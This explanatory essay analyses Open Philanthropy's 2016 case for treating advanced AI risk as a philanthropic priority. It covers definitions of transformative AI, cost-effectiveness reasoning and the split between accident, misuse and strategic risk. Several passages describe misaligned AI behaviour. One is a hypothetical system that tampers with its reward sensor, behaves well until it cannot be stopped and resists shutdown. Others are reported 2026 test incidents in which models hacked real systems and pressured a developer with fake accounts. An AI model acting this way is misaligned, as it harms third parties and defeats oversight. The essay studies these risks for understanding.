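# The 2016 case for making advanced AI risk a top philanthropic priority

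## What Open Philanthropy argued in May 2016

In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grantmaking organisation, decided to make potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) a major priority for the year. Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders, published the reasoning in two blog posts dated 6 May. In the main post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that the cause was extremely important, that other funders had largely neglected it, and that a philanthropist could probably do something useful about it. He expected AI to do more good than harm. The risks he described concerned a future technology that he said might be more than a century away, and he did not think they applied to the systems of 2016.

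### The organisation and the sequence of posts

The organisation that later shortened its name to Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), so in May 2016 it had not yet separated its staff and accounts from GiveWell's. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. By then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion, according to Coefficient Giving (2025).

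Karnofsky's opinion counted for a great deal in the decision. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) explained that Open Philanthropy had deliberately designed its process to give major weight to the views of individual leaders and programme officers. For years he had viewed this cause unfavourably. He first met the idea that a powerful AI might pursue goals at odds with human values in 2007, and in 2012 he wrote a long critique of the nonprofit promoting it, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Hardly any computer scientists endorsed the worry, and he took their silence to mean that they had a good answer to it.

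In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, the long version of the same account, Karnofsky described how he gave up that inference. Open Philanthropy opened a brief investigation in January 2014. Later that year the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for taking the danger seriously in his book *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or pan the book, but it drew a good deal of praise, and the criticisms he read did not persuade him. After a conference on the subject in early 2015, he concluded that there was no strong rebuttal he had yet to hear, and that no academic field could claim the relevant expertise. The conclusion about expertise seems fair, but if nobody was an expert, nobody was well placed to confirm the worry either.

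Open Philanthropy's priorities then changed within about a year. In March 2015 it still ranked biosecurity first among the catastrophic risks it had looked at, and it could not yet tell how crowded the AI cause would be. In August 2015 it published its first overview of the cause, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, as a "shallow investigation", its term for a brief look that helps it decide what to research further. Karnofsky (2016) announced in *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, published on 29 April, that AI would be a major priority, and two posts on 6 May gave the argument. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined the technology and gave odds on its arrival. The main post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity*, made the case for working on AI risk.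 Karnofsky published the account of his change of mind four months later, on 6 September, so hindsight may have made it tidier.

### What counts as transformative AI

Most terms for powerful AI compare it with a human mind, but Karnofsky wanted one based on its effects, because a funder cares how many people a development affects and how much. In his first, rough definition, transformative AI is AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution.

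That leaves a lot to judgement, so Karnofsky added a more detailed definition. AI is transformative in this second sense if it meets at least one of three conditions:

- AI systems could do everything human scientists do, without human help, in developing some other technology, and that technology goes on to become the main driver of a transition on the scale of the two revolutions.
- AI systems could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of total world wages.
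- A technology that is itself a form of AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition.

Neither definition strictly implies the other, but Karnofsky thought that anything satisfying the second would quite likely satisfy the first. He meant the second to help people judge later whether transformative AI had arrived.

The more familiar terms are more demanding. Bostrom uses *superintelligence* for an intellect that far exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. *Artificial general intelligence*, in the definition Karnofsky took from Wikipedia, is a machine's ability to perform any intellectual task that a human can. A system of either kind would very probably count as transformative, but a transformative system need not be either. An AI that could read the scientific literature, form new hypotheses and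 design experiments to test them, but do little else, would fall well short of general intelligence. It would still be transformative if it sped up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did.

The breadth of the term "transformative AI" makes the event more probable, because there are many routes to it and most do not require copying everything a brain does. But the term also covers cases where the worst dangers do not arise. Karnofsky wrote that a globally catastrophic accident makes sense only for some of the AI he would call transformative. The probability of transformative AI is therefore only one input to an estimate of the probability of disaster. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, a view he held with moderate robustness. By this he meant that he was fairly, though not highly, confident that the most thorough investigation possible would also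 arrive at 10% or more.

### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Open Philanthropy chose causes by three criteria, which Coefficient Giving still uses and describes as proxies for cost-effectiveness. *Importance* is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. *Neglectedness* is how little philanthropic money the problem already attracts, because a dollar is thought to go further where few others have spent. *Tractability* is how far philanthropic funding can help make further progress. Karnofsky first developed the scheme around 2013, according to *ITN framework*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, which is a discussion site for effective altruism (the movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good).

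The same entry credits Owen Cotton-Barratt with a quantitative version in late 2014, and 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, popularised it. Here the three criteria become ratios:

> good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The three ratios are importance, tractability, and neglectedness, in that order. Multiplying them cancels the middle quantities and leaves the good that one more dollar does.

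As an invented example, suppose that solving a problem completely would be worth 10 million years of healthy life, or 100,000 years for each percentage point, and that a 1% increase in resources would solve 0.1% of it. If the world already spends $10 million a year on the problem, a 1% increase costs $100,000 and buys 10,000 healthy years, at $10 each. If the world already spends $1 billion a year and nothing else changes, a 1% increase costs $10 million and each healthy year costs $1,000.

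That last step depends on an assumption about returns. Neglectedness deserves so much weight only if each equal percentage increase in resources solves about the same share of the problem, so that later dollars do steadily less. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defends this as the normal pattern, because people take the best opportunities first, but allows that returns might increase at very small scales. That could happen in a field with only a handful of researchers, if it needs a certain number of people before any of them can make much progress. The essay *Against neglectedness* objects more generally that 80,000 Hours gives the criterion too much weight without enough stated justification. William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have since proposed a variant that can handle constant or increasing returns. It replaces neglectedness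 with "leverage", meaning how existing work affects the value of additional work.

80,000 Hours also cautions that neglect is a good sign only when other people have bad reasons for staying away. Up to 2012, Karnofsky believed that computer scientists had good reasons. Once he decided that they had mostly not considered the question, their lack of interest, which had counted against the cause, began to count in its favour.

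In May 2016 Karnofsky gave his verdicts in words rather than calculating them with the formula. 80,000 Hours adopted the now standard definition of tractability, the share of a problem that doubling the resources would solve, only in February 2017, in *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*. Open Philanthropy had much firmer evidence when it set up a fund against lead poisoning in 2024. It could point to around a million deaths a year, philanthropic spending of only $10–15 million a year, and a campaign against lead in Bangladeshi turmeric after which blood lead levels fell by roughly 30%. For AI in 2016 there were no deaths to count, and nobody could observe whether a given project had lowered the risk.

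### Hits-based giving and global catastrophic risk

A funder who insists on strong evidence will never support work on a technology decades away. Karnofsky's answer was a general philosophy of giving that he had published a month earlier, on 4 April. *Hits-based giving* (Karnofsky, 2016) said that Open Philanthropy was open to backing work more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In the post's example, Open Philanthropy would value a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 premature deaths the same as one with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000.

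Karnofsky suspected that philanthropy resembles venture capital, in that a few enormous successes make up for many failures. He cited the Rockefeller Foundation's research on crop yields, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick, who on one historian's account was the sole funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. He acknowledged that survivorship bias might make such a list look more impressive than it should, since fewer histories are written about failed bets. The examples show that large successes happen, but not how many failures a funder must pay for to get one, and the comparison with safer giving depends on that ratio.

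The philosophy also affects how to judge the result fairly. If nine bets in ten are expected to fail, one failure is little evidence of whether the bet was wise, and a funder could use that to excuse almost anything. Open Philanthropy tried to guard against this with working principles that called for assessing the three criteria, considering the best and worst plausible outcomes, and either understanding the field deeply or finding trusted people who do. The 2016 decision should therefore be judged mainly on the reasoning behind it, together with what events since then show about each premise.

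Karnofsky hoped that the hit in AI would be a reduction in *global catastrophic risk*. Open Philanthropy used this deliberately broad term for risks grave enough to change humanity's very long-term path for the worse, from a dramatic slowdown in the growth of living standards to extinction. Nick Beckstead, one of the staff members who would work on AI in 2016, argued in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* (2015) that nobody understands the causes of the last few centuries' progress well enough to be sure that it would resume after hundreds of millions of deaths. He was responding to the view that only outright extinction matters for the distant future, because humanity would recover from anything less.

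The rest of his case multiplies the probability of a catastrophe by the chance that civilisation never fully recovers from it. Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe on that scale is a hundred times as likely as extinction, and that the chance of never fully recovering is 1%. Then the two threaten the long-run future equally, and a funder has no reason to attend to extinction alone. Beckstead considered this argument most debatable for AI, where extinction might be a larger part of the danger. Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had argued that some people would survive a war or a plague in bunkers, but that a hostile superintelligence could search for the survivors.

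### The verdict, and the questions behind it

Karnofsky judged the cause an outlier in importance because he could think of no other development as likely to transform the world on a similar time frame and with so wide a gap between the best and worst outcomes. He rated it high on neglectedness because AI research was large and growing, but few people in the field and very few philanthropists were working to reduce the risks. Tractability had long been his biggest reservation. He claimed only "a reasonable amount of potential" there, but thought that was enough given how highly he rated the cause's importance and neglectedness.

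Whether the high stakes were sufficient depends on how low tractability was. If importance and tractability are multiplied, very high importance can make up for low tractability, but not for zero tractability. Karnofsky admitted that work on a technology so distant and poorly understood might prove futile. A reader who thinks it was bound to be futile should reject the conclusion, however high the stakes.

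Nor do the three criteria settle everything. Karnofsky also thought it would be easy to do harm in this field while trying to do good, he knew that his closest advisers might be reinforcing his views, and he was proposing to commit senior staff time, which Open Philanthropy had less of than money. A funder who wants to repeat the exercise, for AI or for another cause, has these questions to answer:

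1. How much is at stake, and how probable is it?
2. Which distinct risks does the cause contain, and does each call for different work?
3. How much are others already spending on it?
4. Would governments, companies or other donors deal with it anyway?
5. Can work done now help with a problem that may be decades away?
6. Does the field lack people or money?
7. How could the funding make things worse?
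8. Who is likely to disagree, and what do they say when asked?
9. How much staff time and money should the funder commit, and when should it review the decision?

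## Estimating what is at stake

Karnofsky argued that AI may become transformative within a few decades, and that although most of its effects will probably be good, the worst could be a global catastrophe. He argued that such a catastrophe would be so much worse than the problems funders usually work on that a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years is enough to make AI risk a higher priority. He gave a probability for transformative AI but none for catastrophe, though the final estimate depends heavily on how likely catastrophe is.

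### From a 10% chance to a top priority

Karnofsky thought a funder should judge a cause's importance by how large its effects could be in the most extreme scenarios, including unlikely ones. Open Philanthropy had already done this for its work on US policy, where the best cases were worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. For AI, he made a larger comparison, to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He thought most causes, including most of Open Philanthropy's, had no prospect of matching the effects of either.

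Karnofsky expected AI to bring benefits including faster medical diagnosis, fewer road accidents and quicker development of clean energy, and he noted that past technologies had often done great good despite widespread pessimism about them. He also expected many people to become intensely aware of the dangers as transformative AI drew close, and to work to reduce them. This optimism lowers the estimate of risk. It also means that anything a funder does to delay AI does harm by delaying its benefits.

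Even so, Karnofsky judged the stakes high enough to more than make up for the 90% chance that transformative AI would not arrive within 20 years. If a policy reform were worth an illustrative $300 billion a year, a 10% chance of transformative AI would have a higher expected value only if the stakes exceeded $3 trillion a year, about 4% of world output in 2016. A second industrial revolution would be worth far more than that.

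But the two sides of this comparison measure different things. The value of a policy reform is what success would add to the world. The comparable figure for AI is the difference a funder could make to how the transition goes, which is much smaller than the value of the transition itself. Karnofsky considered the gap between the best and worst outcomes, but discounted it only for the chance that transformative AI would arrive. Estimating the funder's effect also requires multiplying by the chance that things would otherwise go badly and by the share of that danger the funding could remove. The policy figures were not expected values either, since he described them as unlikely best cases.

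Karnofsky chose 20 years because philanthropy often takes that long to produce results, especially when it supports the slow growth of a research field. A danger 20 years away is therefore urgent for a philanthropist. If he had thought the chance of transformative AI in that time was negligible, he would have kept the cause but given it a lower priority.

### How an accident could become a catastrophe

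The 2016 posts explained most fully how AI could cause a disaster that nobody intended, though misuse of AI and a race between its developers could also do great harm. The explanation concerns goal-directed systems, which choose actions according to how well those actions serve an objective. Programmers usually have to write the objective as a formula. Karnofsky expected more capable systems to pursue the formula more effectively, and in ways that people would find harder to foresee or understand.

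An AI system can cause trouble when the goal its programmers write down differs from the one they have in mind. Open Philanthropy's overview of August 2015 illustrated this with Bostrom's scenario of an AI that runs a factory, is given the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and converts first the Earth and then much of the observable universe into paperclips. Nobody expected that to happen, but the overview used it to argue that even a harmless-sounding goal can give a powerful system a reason to seize resources that people need. The system might fully understand what its makers had wanted and still pursue the goal they had given it.

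A system that behaves well under its training conditions can also fail when conditions change, because it may not detect the change. Karnofsky believed that many of the most capable systems of 2016 handled such changes badly.

Engineers ordinarily find faults like these in tests, but he gave two reasons why tests might miss them. A harmful action may be hard to tell from a clever one while a system is running, and some behaviour may appear only in complicated real-world situations that no test reproduces.

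Karnofsky gave non-technical readers the example of a reinforcement learning system, which learns to act so as to maximise a numerical reward that it receives from its environment. The AI company DeepMind had built one that played Atari video games. Its reward was the game score, and it learned which controller inputs raised the score. Within the game, it could get more reward only by playing better. A far more capable system acting in the wider world could instead alter the sensor that reports its reward so that the reading always showed the maximum, and then avoid being switched off or repaired for as long as possible. This would be a formally correct solution to the problem the programmers set, but not the one they wanted.

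An example with invented numbers shows why tampering and resisting shutdown go together. Suppose a system tries to maximise its total reward over time, and that honest work earns 10 points an hour while a tampered sensor reports 100. If engineers notice and switch the system off after ten hours, tampering earns 1,000 points, and honest work would earn more after 100 hours. If the system can keep itself running for a year, tampering earns 876,000 points and honest work only 87,600. A system able to work this out would earn the most by behaving well until nobody could stop it. Karnofsky expected tests to miss the problem for a simpler reason. A system might find the strategy only once it was sophisticated and had a great deal of real-world data, so it could look safe in testing and go wrong after deployment.

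The 2015 overview had mentioned the same behaviour as a possible reason for reassurance. A system that set its own reward to the maximum might do little else, which would make it useless but not dangerous. The two views differ on whether the system pursues future reward. If it pursues only the next reading, it gains nothing by preventing a shutdown tomorrow. The example also assumes that training produces a system that aims at the reward signal itself. A system that had only learned habits that scored well in training might never tamper with the sensor. Karnofsky described the researchers' task as designing a system that pursues a real goal in the world, which it can observe only indirectly, rather than a measurement that it can falsify.

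None of this would be catastrophic unless the system were also powerful enough to achieve its goals against human opposition. The overview argued that AI could become this powerful mainly by analogy with evolution. Humans owe their power over other species largely to intelligence, and the advance from our hominid ancestors took little time by evolutionary standards, so a modest further advance might matter just as much. The overview added that engineers can certify a bridge because it does one job in a limited range of conditions, whereas a highly capable AI would work in a huge variety of conditions.

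The analogy makes it plausible that a more intelligent system could dominate, but it doesn't show whether the system would have a harmful goal. The overview acknowledged other gaps in the argument. Losing control would seem to require a system with very broad abilities that acts as an agent, meaning it predicts the results of its possible actions and picks the one it scores highest. Narrower tools might arrive first and change the world so much that the dangers looked quite different. Progress might also be slow enough for people to adapt. Chess programs, for example, took decades to get from the level of a strong human player to beating everyone.

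### The missing probability

Karnofsky's "rough impression" was that the overall likelihood of a catastrophic accident was not high, because he expected people to take precautions, but that it might still be high enough to matter a great deal because so much was at stake. He put no probability on catastrophe in either post. He had heard very large differences of opinion on the question and could imagine changing his own view significantly within a year or so. One of his reservations was that catastrophic accidents might prove fairly easy to prevent, in which case early work would look like a waste.

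A reader can see what the missing number does by filling it in. The expected number of lives saved is

> chance of transformative AI × chance of catastrophe given transformative AI × share of that risk removed × number of people at risk

The table works this out for two cases. It is an illustration, not Open Philanthropy's estimate. The 10% is Karnofsky's estimate, and the 1% is a lower bound he was highly confident in. The chances of catastrophe and the effect of the funding are invented. The last input is the world's population in 2016, assuming the catastrophe kills everyone.

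| | Higher case | Lower case |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI within 20 years | 10% | 1% |
| Catastrophe, given transformative AI | 5% | 0.5% |
| Share of that risk removed by the funding | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| People at risk | 7.4 billion | 7.4 billion |
| Expected lives saved | about 37,000 | about 370 |

In the lower case, each of the first two inputs is a tenth as large, so the answer is a hundredth as large. If the funding cost $100 million, each life saved in expectation would cost about $2,700 in the higher case and $270,000 in the lower one. The hypothetical grant that Karnofsky used to explain hits-based giving prevented a death for every $2,000. AI risk is therefore either roughly as good a use of money as that grant or more than a hundred times worse, and the 2016 posts don't rule out either case. The 0.1% figure is just as uncertain, and it depends on whether early work can help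 at all.

Counting future generations as well makes the numbers far larger in both cases, because extinction would prevent everyone who might have lived later from existing. Even the lower case then looks worthwhile. The argument also comes close to Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger promises a reward so vast that it seems to justify handing over your wallet, however unlikely the promise is to be true. Karnofsky had previously objected to this kind of reasoning about AI risk. He did not accept that a probability must be reasonably high just because nobody can prove it very low.

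In the background post, Karnofsky explained why he thought his new argument was different. His estimate came from a substantial investigation that could have reached a different conclusion, for instance if his technical advisers had found a longer and more varied list of unsolved problems in AI. He also felt able to tell a 10% chance from a smaller one. For example, he gave a chance of 5% or less that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years.

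This is a good defence of the 10%, but it covers only the chance of transformative AI. Karnofsky offered no comparable investigation of the chance of catastrophe, and he called his view of it a rough impression. The pessimistic case is therefore harder to dismiss than his remarks on Pascal's Mugging suggest. To show readers how much of the decision rested on a guess, he could have given a range for the chance of catastrophe, however wide, and said whether AI would still have been a top priority at the low end of that range.

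### Why job loss and inequality ranked lower

Karnofsky also considered harms that widespread use of AI could cause without any accident or misuse. Automating driving, manufacturing and other work might greatly increase inequality and leave many people with worse jobs or none. Karnofsky was tentatively less inclined to work on this because he expected the harm to develop gradually, so that society could respond along the way. He also thought the potential damage was less extreme and less likely to amount to a global catastrophic risk, and he believed the subject was somewhat less neglected than accidents or misuse.

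Karnofsky's second reason is strongest if one accepts a framework that looks for the largest possible effects. The first is weaker. Mass automation was one of the ways AI could meet his own definition of transformative, so it was among the main things he was predicting. He also warned that sudden progress in AI would make every risk harder to prepare for. If progress is fast enough to make accidents more dangerous, it may also be too fast for workers and governments to adjust. In its 2015 overview, Open Philanthropy listed technological unemployment among the concerns it had not examined closely. Karnofsky did say that the ranking could easily change.

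Other critics thought the whole emphasis on future AI was misplaced. In *There is a blind spot in AI research* (*Nature*, October 2016), Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo, who had helped to organise four White House workshops on AI that summer, argued that fears about the future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. They quoted the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who said the real problem with computers was that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world". Hospitals, courts, banks and employers had adopted AI systems, they wrote, but there were no agreed methods for assessing the lasting effects on the people concerned.

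They cited harms that researchers and journalists had measured. The news organisation ProPublica reported in May 2016, the month of Karnofsky's posts, that software judges used to predict reoffending wrongly flagged black defendants at almost twice the rate of white defendants. In Chicago, an algorithm identified people it rated likely to be involved in a shooting. A study found that this made the police more likely to target those people but did not reduce crime.

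Another of their cases resembles the accidents that worried Karnofsky. Researchers had trained a system on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It worked well in most situations but recommended sending patients with asthma home, although asthma puts them at high risk. The hospital had always sent these patients straight to intensive care, so the records rarely showed them going on to need further care. The system learned this pattern correctly but drew a dangerous conclusion from it. The case supports Karnofsky's concern by showing that the mechanism he described was already at work in 2016, but it also counts against his view that the AI systems of the time posed few risks.

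Crawford and Calo called on governments, foundations and companies to invest much more in studying the social effects of AI. They and Karnofsky could each call their own subject neglected because they measured neglect differently. Crawford and Calo looked at public debate, which they thought hypothetical dangers such as a machine takeover had dominated for several years. Karnofsky looked at the work being done to reduce catastrophic risk, which had few people and little money.

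The disagreement over importance is harder to settle because Crawford and Calo did not estimate how many people deployed systems had harmed or how much a grant could help them, so nobody could compare their cause with the calculation above. Work on biased software would have had trouble matching the value of funding AI risk if that value was near 37,000 expected lives, but work on present harms was a serious rival if it was nearer 370. A funder could also check whether work on present harms had succeeded, which was an added advantage.

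### How large the accident risk looks in 2026

In 2016 Karnofsky had to argue from hypothetical AI systems, but by 2026 there were records of real systems doing harm that nobody had asked for. Much of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and from outside organizations that test them.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave a model called Claude Mythos 5 a standard hacking exercise, in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the model's internet access on, and the model ran without the anti-hacking safeguards that Anthropic applies to its publicly released models. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's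 *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

Anthropic also found four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests built by an outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Karnofsky had described a similar failure under changed conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explained that the company's first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four. The company then searched about 481 million, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious. How reassuring this is depends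 on how much one trusts Claude to spot misconduct by other versions of itself.

People have disagreed about whether the fault lay in the models or in the tests. According to a critic's complaints, reproduced by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic at one point told Congress that the break-ins were best understood as a result of the configuration error and not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later backed away from that position. By the end of August the company gave a mixed explanation in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The second fault is a mild version of the paperclip problem. The AISI case supports the mixed explanation, because the internet access in that case was not a mistake.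 But these were hacking exercises with the safeguards off, and the damage was far from catastrophic.

Anthropic's official assessments of the danger have become somewhat less reassuring. Karnofsky and three others wrote the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). It rated the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 the company raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", as the online commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted.

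The new rating rests on a chain of claims. The first in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine its oversight without detection. If this claim is true, the lack of observed severe misalignment is good evidence that there is none, but otherwise it is very weak evidence. The company listed this dependence among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

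Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked the argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they agreed in October that the risk from the models Anthropic had in July was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to its success in training the models to behave well. They considered the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

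This was a fairly light review. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Still, their reasoning suggests the rating may not last, because it depends on the models' limited capabilities and so becomes less reassuring with each stronger model. In November, another METR team examined the risk that AI would speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

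Karnofsky's impression that catastrophic accidents were unlikely overall covered the whole future development of transformative AI. Anthropic and METR were judging particular systems at a particular time, so a low rating for the models of July 2026 does not confirm it. There is more support for his concern that testing would miss bad behaviour. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and disagreed mainly about how sensitive the company's alignment tests were, since a model may detect that it is being tested. The same doubt arose after the AISI incident. XenoSpectrum reported that newer models had behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether better training or awareness of the test explained the improvement.

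There is no agreed way to resolve such doubts. Ajeya Cotra, a former Open Philanthropy researcher, described the science of loss-of-control risk as nascent at best in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She wrote that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or only taught them to do well on the tests. She also reported that a number of researchers and industry leaders now consider the danger urgent enough to justify slowing AI development soon. A funder who repeated the calculation in 2026 would have much better evidence that the accident mechanism is real, but would still have to rely on judgement to estimate the probability of catastrophe.

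## Separating misuse and strategic risks from accidents

An AI system that always did exactly what its operator wanted would remove the accident risk that Karnofsky described, but it would also be an ideal tool for a dictator. Reducing accident risk may therefore do nothing to prevent deliberate harm, or may even make such harm easier, so a funder needs to know which danger a grant addresses.

Suppose, for illustration, that transformative AI carries a 5% chance of catastrophe, with 3 percentage points from accidents and 2 from people misusing AI or fighting over it. Research that removes a tenth of the accident risk lowers the total by 0.3 points, rather than the 0.5 it would if all the risk came from accidents. If the same research also makes AI more useful to people who want to seize power, and so raises the other risk by a tenth, the total falls by only 0.1 points.

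The risks also call for different people, because designing safer training methods and advising on nuclear strategy require different expertise. In 2016 Karnofsky planned separate kinds of grant for them. For accidents, he had in mind academic centres, workshops and individual researchers working on technical problems. For misuse and policy, he wanted institutions with strong policy expertise to work out how governments, companies and researchers should react in various scenarios, and to ask AI researchers what early signs of each scenario would look like.

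### How the categories changed from 2015 to 2017

Open Philanthropy's 2015 overview had separate main headings for "loss of control of advanced agents" and "peace, security, and privacy". The second covered government surveillance, cyberattacks and the military use of AI. Open Philanthropy thought these risks were potentially as important as loss of control, and noted that they had not been a major focus for the most active groups, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford.

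The only support Open Philanthropy cited for this judgement was a conversation with Dario Amodei, who was then one of its scientific advisers and is now chief executive of Anthropic. He may well have been right, but one adviser's opinion is weak evidence for ranking two global dangers equally. Open Philanthropy seems to have known this, because it listed the relative size of misuse and loss of control among its questions for further research.

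In May 2016, Karnofsky divided the risks into misuse, accidents and a remainder, mainly job loss and inequality. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer in charge of the cause, divided them again in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017), a talk to an effective altruism audience. He distinguished misalignment risks, where AI systems do not reliably pursue what their operators intend, from strategic risks, which come from how powerful actors respond to the prospect of transformative AI.

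| Danger | 2015 overview | 2016 post | 2017 talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system pursues the wrong objective | Loss of control | Accident | Misalignment |
| People use AI to attack or oppress others | Peace, security and privacy | Misuse | Strategic |
| Developers race and neglect safety | Not discussed | A cause of accidents | Strategic |
| States fear a rival's AI and act first | Peace, security and privacy | Not listed | Strategic |
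| Job loss and inequality | Other concerns | Other | No separate category |

The treatment of racing changed the most. Karnofsky mentioned it in one sentence as a reason why institutions might take too few precautions against accidents, whereas Dewey treated it as a problem in its own right. Both described the same danger, but the change affects whom a funder should pay. The natural response to racing as just one cause of accidents is to develop safety methods that a hurried developer would still use, but if the problem is how governments and companies behave, the funder also needs people who understand those institutions.

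Karnofsky's list no longer included the fear that one state's progress might provoke another, but Dewey raised it again in his talk as the possibility of pre-emptive conflict.

Dewey also defined misuse more broadly than Karnofsky, who had written of authoritarians, terrorists and other power-seekers. Dewey included any government or company that gained a strong lead in AI and used it against the interests of most people, for instance by changing how resources and rights are distributed. His definition therefore covered some of the inequality that Karnofsky had ranked lower, treating it as a problem of who holds power.

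Dewey's division is probably more useful to a funder than Karnofsky's because it sorts risks by what has to change, the AI system or the conduct of the people who control it, rather than by whether anyone intended the harm. But Dewey's "strategic" category includes both a terrorist with a stolen model and two superpowers in an arms race, and a measure that helps with one may make the other worse.

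### How misuse could become a catastrophe

Karnofsky described how AI could speed up the development of some other, enormously powerful technology, which an authoritarian government, a terrorist group or another power-seeker could then get hold of. He thought the possible damage was nearly limitless if the technology was powerful enough, and that the effects on the world could be permanent. He did not name the technology, but obvious candidates are an engineered disease for a terrorist and a surveillance system that no opposition could escape for a dictator.

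Cyberattacks were a more concrete worry. In a passage that Open Philanthropy quoted in 2015, Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student in machine learning who also advised the organization, pointed out that more and more physical objects were connected to the internet. An attacker with suitable software might, for example, take over large numbers of cars and use them as weapons. A small group could prepare such an attack, so it would be hard to detect in advance. Governments can restrict nuclear weapons partly by controlling uranium and plutonium, but AI needs no particular raw material. Steinhardt added that even a group with little computing power could get more by hijacking other people's computers. The largest network of hijacked computers up to then had included 30 million machines.

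These arguments are weaker if defenders get the same tools. A government with better AI can also design vaccines faster or find flaws in its own software before attackers do. The danger is greatest where attack inherently takes fewer resources than defence, or where attackers adopt new tools sooner. Karnofsky did not try to establish either condition. He cautioned that misuse scenarios should not dominate thinking about AI any more than they should for other powerful technologies, and asked only whether anything done now could lay the groundwork for avoiding them.

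He also thought there were important technical problems to work on, but only "preliminarily" felt that there was useful work on misuse and policy. He worried that paying people to talk about misuse might encourage bad regulation. One of his suggestions was that if technical research showed that accidents were easy to prevent, people could turn their attention to misuse. That would help a funder decide where to look next, but it would not itself protect anyone from misuse by terrorists.

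### How rivalry could become a catastrophe

Strategic risks can arise even if no one is malicious. Dewey expected people to eventually exert most of their influence over the world through AI systems, much as they came to get most of their energy from new sources during the industrial revolution. A country or company that foresees this may see a chance to gain influence and fear losing it, so it may start a race or attack a rival before the rival gets too far ahead. Racing also makes accidents more likely, because it gives competitors a reason to spend time and money on getting ahead instead of on safety.

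Amodei had identified a particularly dangerous version of this, which Open Philanthropy included in its 2015 overview. An advanced AI system might greatly improve or take over the management and strategy of a country's military operations. Unlike AI in individual weapons, this could change the balance of an entire war. Nuclear deterrence works only while each side believes it could still strike back after an attack. A state that expected its rival's AI to remove that ability might feel pressure to act while it still could, so expecting such a system could be destabilising even if nobody ever built one. Amodei suggested that this might be among the most serious, least studied and hardest to address risks of advanced AI.

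By Open Philanthropy's three criteria, then, the risk may have been very important and very neglected, but with low tractability. The 2015 overview raised the question of whether funders could borrow methods from nuclear weapons policy, but in May 2016 Karnofsky described the policy work he wanted in general terms and did not mention deterrence.

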